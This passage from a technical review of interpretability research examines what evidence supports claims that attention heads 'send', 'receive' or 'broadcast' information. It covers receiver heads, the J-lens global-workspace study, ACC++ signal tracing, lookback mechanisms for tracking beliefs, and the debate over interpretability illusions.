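The third difference is what each paper compares a score with. Yamagiwa and colleagues rank all pairs together. In GPT-2 small, the norms of QK matrices shrink with depth while those of OV matrices grow, and for values the score tends to be lower where its denominator is larger. Scores from different depths are therefore not really comparable. The map compares a pair only with others of the same kind and the same separation in layers, which should remove some of the effect of depth. A raw score could therefore be decent for judging whether a pair is unusual among similar pairs, even if it is bad for ranking all pairs together.

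Neither study shows how well these results carry over to current large models. The largest model in either has 6.9 billion parameters. In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, which leads to ties in some of the statistics Yamagiwa and colleagues compute. Many also encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the matrix linking the two depends on how far apart the tokens are. *Talking Heads* lists this as an obstacle to computing scores for queries and keys at all. The map includes such scores for the Pythia models, which use rotation, but its formula omits the rotation.

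### Possible connections and actual traffic

The map's author says that it "charts potential connectivity, not traffic", and that the evidence for it comes from one ability, copying from context. Weight geometry alone supports a claim of connection, as this report uses the term, and can also show that the overlap is unusual for heads of that kind.

Even that can overstate how much heads communicate. Head 4.7, the writer in the pair at 15.7 standard deviations, is also the most prominent hub that Yamagiwa and colleagues found. Many earlier heads write where it reads, and many later heads read where it writes. But they found that it mostly attends to its own position. It therefore takes information from the stream at one token and writes some version of it back at the same token, where later heads could have read the original anyway. The researchers say further work would have to separate what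 the head contributes from what the stream carries without it.

Showing that one component influences another requires an intervention, and the geometry helps interpret the result. When *Talking Heads* removed term 8.6.2, the name mover's attention changed, but the effect could have passed through an MLP layer. The strong overlap between this term and the name mover's queries makes a direct route likely, though a path patch on the same term would be a better test.

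The evidence for a message's content also goes beyond the weights. On ordinary IOI sentences, the S-Inhibition heads' outputs are positive or negative along these directions depending on which name comes first. When the researchers set the value by hand, the name mover avoided the corresponding name. Together, this correlation and this intervention come close to what a claim of content requires for these sentences. The researchers used the weights to choose which direction to examine, but they had to run the model to learn what it meant.

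It is harder to tell from the weights whether the overlaps have a function. In the Pythia models, head pairs start with chance-level overlap, and by step 1,000 of training most pairs overlap more than chance for queries and keys, so training clearly produces the overlaps. But this doesn't have to be because one head's output helped the other. Heads in every layer of GPT-2 also read the token embeddings more than chance would predict, and two heads that both give those directions more weight will tend to overlap whether or not either uses what the other writes.

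*Talking Heads* contains a more direct experiment on Pythia-160m, where head 6.6 is an inhibition head. The researchers took the head's dominant term from the finished model and added it to the same head at earlier checkpoints, which made inhibition stronger. Perhaps the name mover could already respond to the signal before the inhibition head sent it at full strength. If so, the inhibition head may have grown stronger because the name mover could already read its signal. That would begin to support a claim about function, but establishing the claim would require the retraining test, with the gradient from the name mover to the inhibition head blocked.

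## What is shown when part of a model is said to receive or broadcast?

An inhibition head and a name mover form a pair in which one head writes and the other reads. Researchers also use "receive" and "broadcast" for a single part of a model without naming its partners. "Broadcast" is a stronger claim than "send" because it requires one source, many readers, and a change in what each reader does when the source changes.

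The first two conditions are easy to meet in a transformer, because nearly every component's output is available to many later ones. The condition about change is harder to meet, because researchers have to intervene and check each reader separately. Suppose ten components read from a source, and changing the source changes the model's answer. One of the ten may have caused the whole change in the answer, while the other nine did not respond to the change in the source.

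### Heads that keep returning to a few sentences

*Thought Anchors*, which introduced "receiver heads", examines which sentences in a long chain of reasoning matter most to the rest of it. Its experiments used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a model with 48 layers of 40 heads, and ten hard maths problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. One correct and one incorrect attempt at each problem gave 20 reasoning traces, with an average of 144 sentences.

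For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then worked out how much attention each sentence gets from later ones, leaving out its nearest neighbours. A head that spreads its attention widely gives most sentences similar scores, while a head that keeps returning to two or three gives those a much higher score than the rest. The researchers measured the difference with kurtosis:

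$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of sentence $i$, $\bar a$ is the average score and $n$ is the number of sentences. The fourth powers make extreme scores count far more than moderate ones. In a trace of 100 sentences, a head that divides its attention equally among 50 sentences has a kurtosis of 1, while a head that attends to only one has a kurtosis of about 98.

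Kurtosis depends on a distribution's shape, not its scale. A head also scores 98 if it gives 99 sentences equal attention and the remaining one 1% more. Real attention is too noisy for that to happen often, but a high kurtosis doesn't by itself show that a head gives much of its attention to the sentences it singles out.

Receiver heads are the heads with the highest kurtosis, and "broadcasting" sentences are the ones they attend to most. They tend to attend to sentences in which the model makes a plan, expresses doubt or checks its work, and much less to routine calculations. In one trace, where the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, the receiver heads mostly attend to sentences that start a computation or state a key conclusion.

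The label picks out a fairly stable trait. The researchers computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the scores correlated at .67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60 between pairs of heads. But the figure for randomly chosen heads was .45, so much of this agreement comes from something attention heads have in common generally.

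Part of this could be due to position, because a head divides a fixed amount of attention among sentences. By sentence 20, there might be two earlier sentences worth returning to, each getting half, and by sentence 100 there might be ten, each getting a tenth. This lowers the scores of late sentences. But heads also attend more to nearby text, and every sentence that follows a late sentence is close to it, which raises its score. The researchers acknowledge that position confounds their analysis. They found no evidence in exploratory checks that it invalidated any result, but their only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences.

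### From attention to influence

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions, because very different weights could often produce much the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that the weights a model learned can still be informative even if other weights would produce the same prediction.

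Strong attention from a head to a sentence is not enough to show that the head *receives* information from it. The vector that the head copies from the sentence may be close to zero, in which case the head copies almost nothing. Even if the vector is large, later components may not use it.

The researchers state that attention isn't a causal measure, and they don't rely on it alone. In one check, they had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a replacement. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. If the later sentences come out differently, the original sentence influenced them. Sentences that got more attention from the receiver heads also tended to have more influence, with an average rank correlation of .22. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the relationship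 is probably real, but it is weak, since one ranking accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the other.

In another check, they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This comes closest to a test of broadcasting, because it changes one source and records the effect at many later places. The scores from the receiver heads correlated with this measure at .19. But because every head was blocked at once, the check can't show whether the effect passed through the receiver heads.

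The researchers also ablated the heads themselves, on 32 problems that the intact model got right 64.1% of the time. The controls were other heads from the same layers, mostly chosen at random.

| Heads ablated (out of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

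The gap in the last row is statistically significant (p = .02), which the paper takes as evidence that receiver heads matter more for reasoning than other heads. They may, but removing the control heads did nearly three quarters as much damage. That row also counts more than a quarter of the model's heads as receivers. The agreement of .60 was among 16 heads, and the correlation of .22 used 64. The set of 128 contains all of those heads, and removing it made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that long reasoning gives a model many chances to correct its errors. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment shows little about what the most receiver-like heads do.

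An ablation like this removes everything a head does, including whatever it does with sentences that aren't "broadcasting". A better test would block only the receiver heads' attention to one broadcasting sentence. It would compare the effect with that of blocking other heads from the same sentence, and with that of blocking the receiver heads from a sentence they mostly ignore.

The evidence about function is even weaker. When the researchers gave the same traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which had no training on reasoning, its receiver heads were less selective. The most-attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base version. But a second reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, did not differ from its base model in this way, and the researchers call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

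"Receiver head" is a fair name for a head with narrow attention, if it means only that. There is only weak evidence that these heads pass on information from the broadcasting sentences and that the later reasoning depends on it.

### A ranking with a new name

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Hiding in Plain Sight* to try to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the reasoning that a company publishes from its own model. They delete important sentences from the reasoning before publication. To find these sentences, they add up the attention each one gets through the receiver heads, and they write that this broadcasting score "identifies which sentences are influential".

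The evidence doesn't support that step. *Thought Anchors* found that the score predicts influence slightly better than chance, and recommended it mainly because it takes little compute. A weak predictor can still be worth using on thousands of traces if better methods take too much compute, but it can't identify the influential sentences in a particular trace.

As a check, Hartman and colleagues had a teacher model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and a student (Llama-3.2-3B) score the sentences of 128 traces, each through its own receiver heads. After the student had trained on the teacher's reasoning about maths problems, the two rankings correlated at .78, and the researchers conclude that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors. But the correlation was already .70 before that training, and on a second set of questions it rose from .67 to .71. Something about the text evidently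 draws the attention of both models, whether or not one has learned from the other. It could be a sentence's importance or its position, which would affect both rankings alike because both models read the same traces.

Their method may still work, and they report that it makes distillation less effective for several pairs of models. That wouldn't validate the score, because the method first narrows the candidates to certain categories of sentence (expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks) and uses the score only to choose which of those to delete. Deleting a model's plans might well make its reasoning harder to learn from, however much attention the plans get. Testing whether the score contributes would require comparing these deletions with deletions of low-scoring sentences from the same categories.

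### A workspace and a lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make a much larger claim about broadcasting and test it more directly. They work at Anthropic, and most of their experiments use its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published three invited responses with the paper, under the title *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory the paper borrows.

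Bernard Baars introduced the idea of a global workspace in 1988. He proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work quickly, in parallel and mostly in isolation. The workspace connects them by selecting one piece of information at a time and sending it to every processor, so that any of them can act on it. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long fibres might do this by amplifying the selected information, sustaining it and sharing it across the cortex. In this theory, information is broadcast only if every processor receives the same content.

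Gurnee and colleagues looked for a counterpart by searching for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change to the residual stream at some layer and position. That change alters the final layer's stream, both there and at later positions. A Jacobian is the matrix that gives the rate of each such change, and the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

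$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,p}}\right], \qquad p' \ge p$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $p$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "France" at layer 50 is the one along which a small push does most, on average, to make the model output "France" now or later. (The logit lens more crudely assumes that this direction is the same at every layer.) Averaging should pick out concepts that could come up in the model's output in many contexts, rather than a word it happens to be about to output in one.

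Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers therefore define the J-space as all sums of a small number of them, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. They compare its contents to the information people can consciously access, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. The case for broadcasting doesn't depend on that comparison.

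The evidence that part of a model receives or broadcasts comes in some tests from intervening on the model, and in others from looking for features that a workspace ought to have.

| What Gurnee and colleagues examined | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different questions after a swap of one concept for another | Intervention | The answer followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials |
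| Answers to two-step questions after a swap of the unspoken middle step | Intervention | The answer followed in 70% of trials |
| Reports of a concept planted in the prompt, after ablation of "broadcast heads" | Intervention | The rate of correct reports fell from .54 to .09 |
| How strongly the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens directions | Resemblance | Up to about 10 times as strongly as random directions |
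| How many J-lens directions are active at once | Resemblance | About 25 |
| Where the lens shows persistent, abstract content | Resemblance | From about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers |

### Swapping France for China

The first row describes the paper's direct test of broadcasting. The researchers prompted the model for different facts about the same country, such as its capital, language and continent. They replaced the "France" component of the stream with the same amount of "China" at every position across a band of middle layers. They made the same swap for each prompt, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

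They did the same with months, animals and number words, using four questions and twelve swaps for each of the four categories. The model's top answer changed to the correct new one in 76 of the 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The researchers say the model may compute with small numbers outside the workspace, or the J-lens directions for number words may be wrong.

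A broadcast claim requires the *same* swap to change all the answers, so a 40% success rate is weaker evidence for one than it sounds, even for an intervention this crude. If each of the four answers had followed a swap 40% of the time independently, all four would have done so about one time in 40. The successes evidently cluster, since countries did better than number words, so the true figure should be higher for countries. The total of 76 doesn't show how often one swap changed all four answers.

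Another concern is that the "France" direction may already contain some of "Paris". Swapping it would then change the answer without any component looking up a capital. The two-step questions help address this concern. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In such cases the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if later components use the middle step to compute the answer.

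Another of their controls shows that most of the effect depends on the J-space. The researchers built representations of the unspoken middle steps without the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the relevant J-space directions downstream.

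Some parts of the model don't seem to read the J-space even when the information is there. Given a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then named the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it said Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in every version of the task, so what the lens displays at a given moment isn't necessarily in use. (The Spanish words of the passage were also still there to imitate, and the swap didn't touch those.)

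The researchers take this as support for their theory, because people also do many practised things without conscious access. But "global" is then a slightly odd word, because in Baars's theory the broadcast reaches every processor, including those that don't need it. Here the evidence is that some later computations respond and others don't.

### What the structure adds

The other kind of evidence is weaker. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out in their commentary that J-lens directions might be unusually influential because of how the lens selects them. It picks directions in which a small push has a large effect on the model's output, so it isn't surprising if later MLP layers amplify them more than random ones. A fairer comparison would use directions that affect the final layer just as strongly but don't correspond to any token.

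This objection has much less force against the swaps. The lens selects the "China" direction because it makes the model say "China", but that doesn't guarantee that it will make the model say "Beijing" when asked about a capital. Butlin and colleagues agree that the central finding isn't trivial. They think the paper strongly supports a *privileged set* of representations that the model can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form a single stream with shared mechanisms. They also note that broadcasting in the classic sense needs separate modules to broadcast to, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of any.

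Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, and list the wide connections of J-lens directions among the similarities to the brain. They mainly objected that an early draft hadn't shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded with an experiment that blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations reflected the blend roughly in proportion. From about 38% of the way through the model, they sat near one country or the other, with a sharp switch between the two. This matches the theory's prediction about entry to the workspace well. It is less relevant to broadcasting, since a model could settle firmly on one country and then use that result in only one place. The switch also appears in the activations as a whole, although it develops somewhat sooner in the J-space.

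Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot for a workspace, since human working memory holds three or four. In further experiments with lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any point, and one or two at any single layer. The figure of 25 seems to come partly from clusters of related words that together represent one idea.

The ablation of "broadcast heads" tests for a causal role as well as a resemblance. The researchers used the model's weights to choose the 1% of heads in the middle layers that most faithfully copy J-lens directions between positions, and then removed them. The model largely stopped reporting concepts that the researchers had planted earlier in the prompt, while removing random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. Its ordinary predictions changed little, with a different most likely next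 token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. So these heads seem to carry content that the model's reports depend on. Butlin and colleagues caution that the scores used to select the heads are averages, and that individual heads might carry only fragments of the J-space.

These heads do a similar job to the ones in *Thought Anchors* but have almost the opposite name. Any attention head takes information from one position and adds information at another, so researchers can call it a receiver or a broadcaster depending on which step they have in mind.

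### One reader or many?

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models and also worked on *Thought Anchors*, wrote the third commentary. He reports replicating the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and finds the evidence for a shared working memory overwhelming. He is less convinced by the details of the structural evidence, and suspects that some of it has other explanations or won't hold in other models. He offers no strong opinion on whether the result is like a global workspace.

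Nanda also gives a reason to expect something like broadcasting. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction, much as programmers agree on a common data format. If only one circuit reads a concept, and only when one other circuit has produced it, the two could use a private direction instead. On this view, the J-space is closer to a shared format than to a sender. The "source" in the France experiment is a direction in the stream that the experimenters set by hand, regardless of which component would normally have written there.

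That is a reasonable way to understand "one source", and the swaps show that changing it changes several kinds of answer, but they don't show that it has several readers. Nanda's own example of how models recall facts shows why. At the "Michael Jordan" token, MLP layers look up basketball, Chicago and much else together, before the text has determined which of them will be needed. Later heads then retrieve the facts relevant to the question. If countries work in the same way, one group of MLP layers might read "China" and write out the capital, the language and the continent at once. Swapping the direction would then change every answer exactly as it did in the experiment, even though the direction had only one group of readers.

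Path patching could distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers could give the "China" direction to one candidate reader at a time, leave "France" in place for the others, and see which answers change. If different readers controlled the capital, the language and the continent, the France direction would meet all three conditions for a broadcast, at least for countries.

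## Can the message itself be isolated and its content checked?

When researchers patch a head's output, they replace all of it, including any parts the receiver doesn't use. If the model's answer changes, some part of the output mattered, but the experiment doesn't show which part or what information it carried.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turn the search for that part into a precise problem called attention-causal communication (ACC). Given a head that attends from one token to another on one prompt, the task is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head wouldn't have attended to that token if those components hadn't written into that subspace. The signal is what those components wrote into the subspace.

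This is stricter than most uses of the word because it specifies the writers, the reader, the directions and the event that the signal caused. It also doesn't require a second prompt, because the comparison is always with the same case without the signal.

### Where to look for a signal

There are infinitely many subspaces to search. Franco and Crovella narrow them down with a singular value decomposition, which *Talking Heads* had used to split heads into single directions. They apply it to the reader's QK matrix. The raw score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$ then becomes a sum:

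$$A'_{ds} = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the streams at the attending and attended positions. Each term multiplies the amount of one direction, $u_k$, in $x_d$ by the amount of a partner direction, $v_k$, in $x_s$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ weights the product.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a few large positive terms usually account for the score on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, typically 20 or fewer of a head's 64 and often two or three. They treat the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise. For example, if the terms are 5, 3, 1, −1 and −2, the last three are noise and the first two carry the signal. They also found that the relevant directions depend on the prompt, which a composition score can't show because it uses only the weights.

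Singular vectors are a product of matrix algebra, so there is no obvious reason for a message to lie along one. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a toy model whose features (directions that stand for particular properties) they could observe directly. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained one head to attend from any token containing feature A to any token containing feature B. The trained QK matrix had one large singular value, with its singular vectors $u$ along A and $v$ along B.

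They also prove a more general result. If $x_1$ is the feature that matters in the attending token, and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can appear there, then

$$u_1 \propto (XX^T)^{-1} x_1$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^T$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the alignment is exact. Otherwise the singular vector tilts away from the relevant feature, which reduces interference from features that overlap with it. In a larger run, with 100 features and 20 pairs that the head had to detect, all the relevant features still lined up with singular vectors.

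That run gave each pair a different importance. If two pairs mattered equally, their singular values would be equal, and the decomposition could return any rotation of the two directions, neither of which need match a feature. Features in a real model also can't be observed directly, so the researchers test a consequence of alignment, that a few terms should account for each attention score. They report that GPT-2 and Pythia fit this prediction. This is reasonable but indirect support for treating singular directions as candidate messages. A single direction is also a poor fit for the trace of a preceding token, which seems to occupy many directions.

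### How ACC++ finds the signals

A head's attention to a token depends on the scores of all the tokens, because softmax normalizes across them. ACC replaced softmax with a simpler linear measure. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the method by Franco and Crovella, defines this measure as the attended token's score minus the average score of the others.

This can credit the wrong components. Suppose three tokens score 3, 1 and 0, and a signal lowers the last score to −10. The linear measure for the first token rises from 2.5 to 7.5, but its share of the attention rises only from 0.84 to 0.88, because the last token was already getting very little.

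A successor, ACC++, uses softmax itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe the procedure, which needs only one run of the model:

1. Choose a head and the two tokens, and write the stream at the attending token as the sum of what earlier components wrote there.
2. Project each component's output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates.
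3. Rank the candidates by how much they contribute to the head's attention to the chosen token.
4. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

A parallel search covers the attended side. It removes a candidate by removing what a component wrote along one direction at every position the head can attend to, because those positions compete for the head's attention.

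The ranking uses a method called integrated gradients. Let $C_{ij}$ be what candidate $i$ adds to the score of position $j$, and let $p_j(t)$ be the attention that position $j$ would get if every score were multiplied by $t$. The importance of candidate $i$ for attention to position $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\,\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

The bracket measures how much more the candidate adds to the chosen position's score than to the attention-weighted average of the other scores. A candidate that raises every score equally gets zero.

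Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 1. The first gets $e^3/(e^3 + e + e)$, or 0.79, of the attention. If one signal adds 2 to the first token's score and nothing to the others, removing it makes all three scores 1, and the first token's share falls to 0.33. If the signal instead adds 2 to every score, removing it leaves scores of 1, −1 and −1, and the first token still gets 0.79.

Now suppose that the advantage of 2 comes from three signals, worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and that the threshold is 0.5. Removing the largest leaves the first token with 0.53 of the attention. Removing the next leaves it with 0.38, which is below the threshold, so the search stops. The smallest signal is left off the list, though it works in the same way as the others.

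ACC++ sets the threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 times an even share of the attention. With three tokens, 1.5 times an even share is 0.5, as in the example. At 2.5 times, the threshold would be 0.83, and the head wouldn't count as attending to the first token. Franco and colleagues chose this range because unusually concentrated attention begins to stand out there in the models they examined, and they leave a more principled rule to future work. A signal missing from the list may therefore still have had an effect.

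ACC++ also works on models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, a technique *Talking Heads* had listed as an obstacle. It applies the rotation to the token vectors first, so each head still has a single QK matrix to decompose. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, introduced another way to break down attention, for graphs that trace a model's computation on one prompt.

To build a circuit, Franco and colleagues start from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, find the signals behind each head's attention, and repeat the search on the heads that wrote those signals. The table gives the average number of links in an IOI circuit and the share of signals whose automatically generated description did better than chance.

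| Model | Links with ACC | Links with ACC++ | Signals with a description that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The new circuits are reported to be 2 to 10 times smaller than the old ones, but individual figures vary more, from 1.6 times fewer components for IOI in Pythia-160M to over 100 times fewer links for a pronoun task in Gemma-2 2B. The reduction suggests that many of ACC's links weren't needed to explain the attention. Most of the remaining signals use a single singular direction.

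### Causal for attention or for the answer?

The 2025 paper claims a "provable causal relationship to attention patterns". A signal can meet that standard without affecting the model's output.

Attention sinks show why a signal's effect on attention doesn't establish its effect on the answer. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, usually to the first token. The poster reports signals that cause this. Removing one would change the head's attention, so it is a cause of the attention pattern. But the head may copy almost nothing from the first token, in which case the signal mainly keeps the head from copying rather than passing it information. Removing the signal could still affect the answer if the head then copied something harmful instead.

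ACC++ also misses some messages that affect the answer. Each of its links ends in a head's queries or keys, so it can't detect a message that enters a head's values. In the IOI circuit, for example, the position signal enters the values of the S-Inhibition heads.

Within its scope, ACC++ isolates a more direct effect than path patching does. It changes only what enters the reader's own attention calculation, whereas path patching lets an influence pass through MLP layers on its way to the reader. However, when the writer is an MLP layer, ACC++ doesn't trace what led that layer to write the signal.

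Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately. They ablated and amplified ACC++ signals on IOI sentences, which changed the models' performance much more than the same interventions on random signals. The interventions barely changed the residual stream: the cosine similarity between the stream before and after was close to 0.99. Many of these signals therefore also affect the answer, but this is a finding about IOI and doesn't follow from the way ACC++ selects signals.

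Subtracting a message is a form of ablation, so it can't show what the message was about. To test that, researchers have to replace the message with another and predict the result.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with simple stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and sets of 80 stories that the model answered correctly.

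They propose that the model uses a mechanism they call a lookback, which they describe in terms borrowed from programming. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to useful content, the payload. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token. The pointer supplies an attention head's query and the address supplies the matching key, so the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one. The induction pair is similar but needs only the address, because the repeated token itself supplies the query.

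In these stories, the reference information is an ordering ID, which marks a character, object or drink as first or second. The model answers by using the IDs of Carla and the cup to find the drink's ID ("second"), and then using that ID to find the word "coffee".

To test the second stage, the researchers took the stream at the last token from a different story and inserted it into the original run. The other story introduced Carla and the cup first and used new drinks, so its correct answer was "tea". If the last token already held the payload, the model should output "tea". If it held only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the *original* story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

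Both predictions held, but at different depths. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The "beer" result is particularly convincing because neither general damage to the model nor copying the other story's answer is likely to produce it so reliably.

Another experiment tested whether the address and pointer have to match. The researchers swapped the ordering information at the character and object tokens. On its own, this swap should change both the pointer and the address, so they still match and the answer stays the same. But when the researchers also froze the stream at the drink tokens, which hold the addresses, only the pointer changed. Swaps between layers 20 and 34 then made the model name the other drink.

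Some stories also state that one character can see what the other does. In these stories, the model seems to use another lookback to link the sentence about visibility to the question. Changing the stream at the visibility sentence altered the answer only between layers 10 and 23, and changing it at the later tokens worked only after layer 31. In between, neither change alone altered the answer, but both together did. We would expect this if an address and a pointer had to agree. The researchers have good evidence that something fills the role of payload, but much less about its content, which they say can't be determined exactly from stories with only two characters.

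The same limitation applies to the ordering IDs. With two drinks, "first" and "further back" pick out the same drink, so these swaps alone can't show whether the pointer carries a number in a sequence or some other distinction between the two. The swaps also don't identify a sender, because they replace the stream at a token, and many components have contributed to that stream. And because the experiments used only stories that the model got right, they don't show whether its ordinary mistakes come from a wrong pointer. Mistakes with that cause would be evidence that the pointer can misrepresent, which is Harding's condition for a representation.

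Even so, this is some of the best evidence for content in a language model. The labels "pointer", "address" and "payload" each led to a different prediction about what a swap would do. The researchers also found similar effects in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

### Waking a dormant route

Prakash and colleagues swapped the full stream and also small subspaces, which they found by searching for directions whose replacement produced the predicted answer. Such searches can mislead because patching a direction can change the answer even if the model never normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

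Their example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It copies its input to the first and third of three hidden units and leaves the second at zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first has no effect on it. The table shows what happens when researchers run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5.

| What the researcher patches | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
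|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The diagonal between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch changes the output exactly as the patch to unit 3 does, though patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone has no effect. Unit 1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while unit 2 is connected to the output but never varies. Patching along the diagonal uses the variation in unit 1 to push unit 2 away from zero, which activates a path to the output that no ordinary input activates.

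This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carried the IOI position signal, both in the MLP layer between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

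| What they patched | MLP layer | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that they treat as unread | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP layer seems to carry nearly half the signal, but most of its effect disappears when the researchers remove the part that can't reach the layer's output, and patching the whole layer slightly *strengthens* the right answer. The direction in the stream passes both checks. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect than the original after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect evidently doesn't require anything the layer has learned.

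They found the same pattern when they patched a single direction to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They argue that it also explains why a small change to one layer's weights can edit a fact even when other tests suggest that the model doesn't store the fact in that layer. The change may open a dormant route.

A successful patch may show only how a reader *would* respond to something that no writer normally sends. The lookback results are less vulnerable to this problem, because swapping the whole stream produced the same effects as swapping the small subspaces. The ACC++ signals are also partly protected, because their directions come from what the reader's weights respond to, and removing a signal only takes away something that a component actually wrote. But if one component always adds 5 along a direction and another always subtracts 5, the two together pass nothing on. Removing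 only the positive contribution could still change the reader's attention, and ACC++ would then list it as a signal.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' technical definition. A test based on that definition would therefore reject some explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

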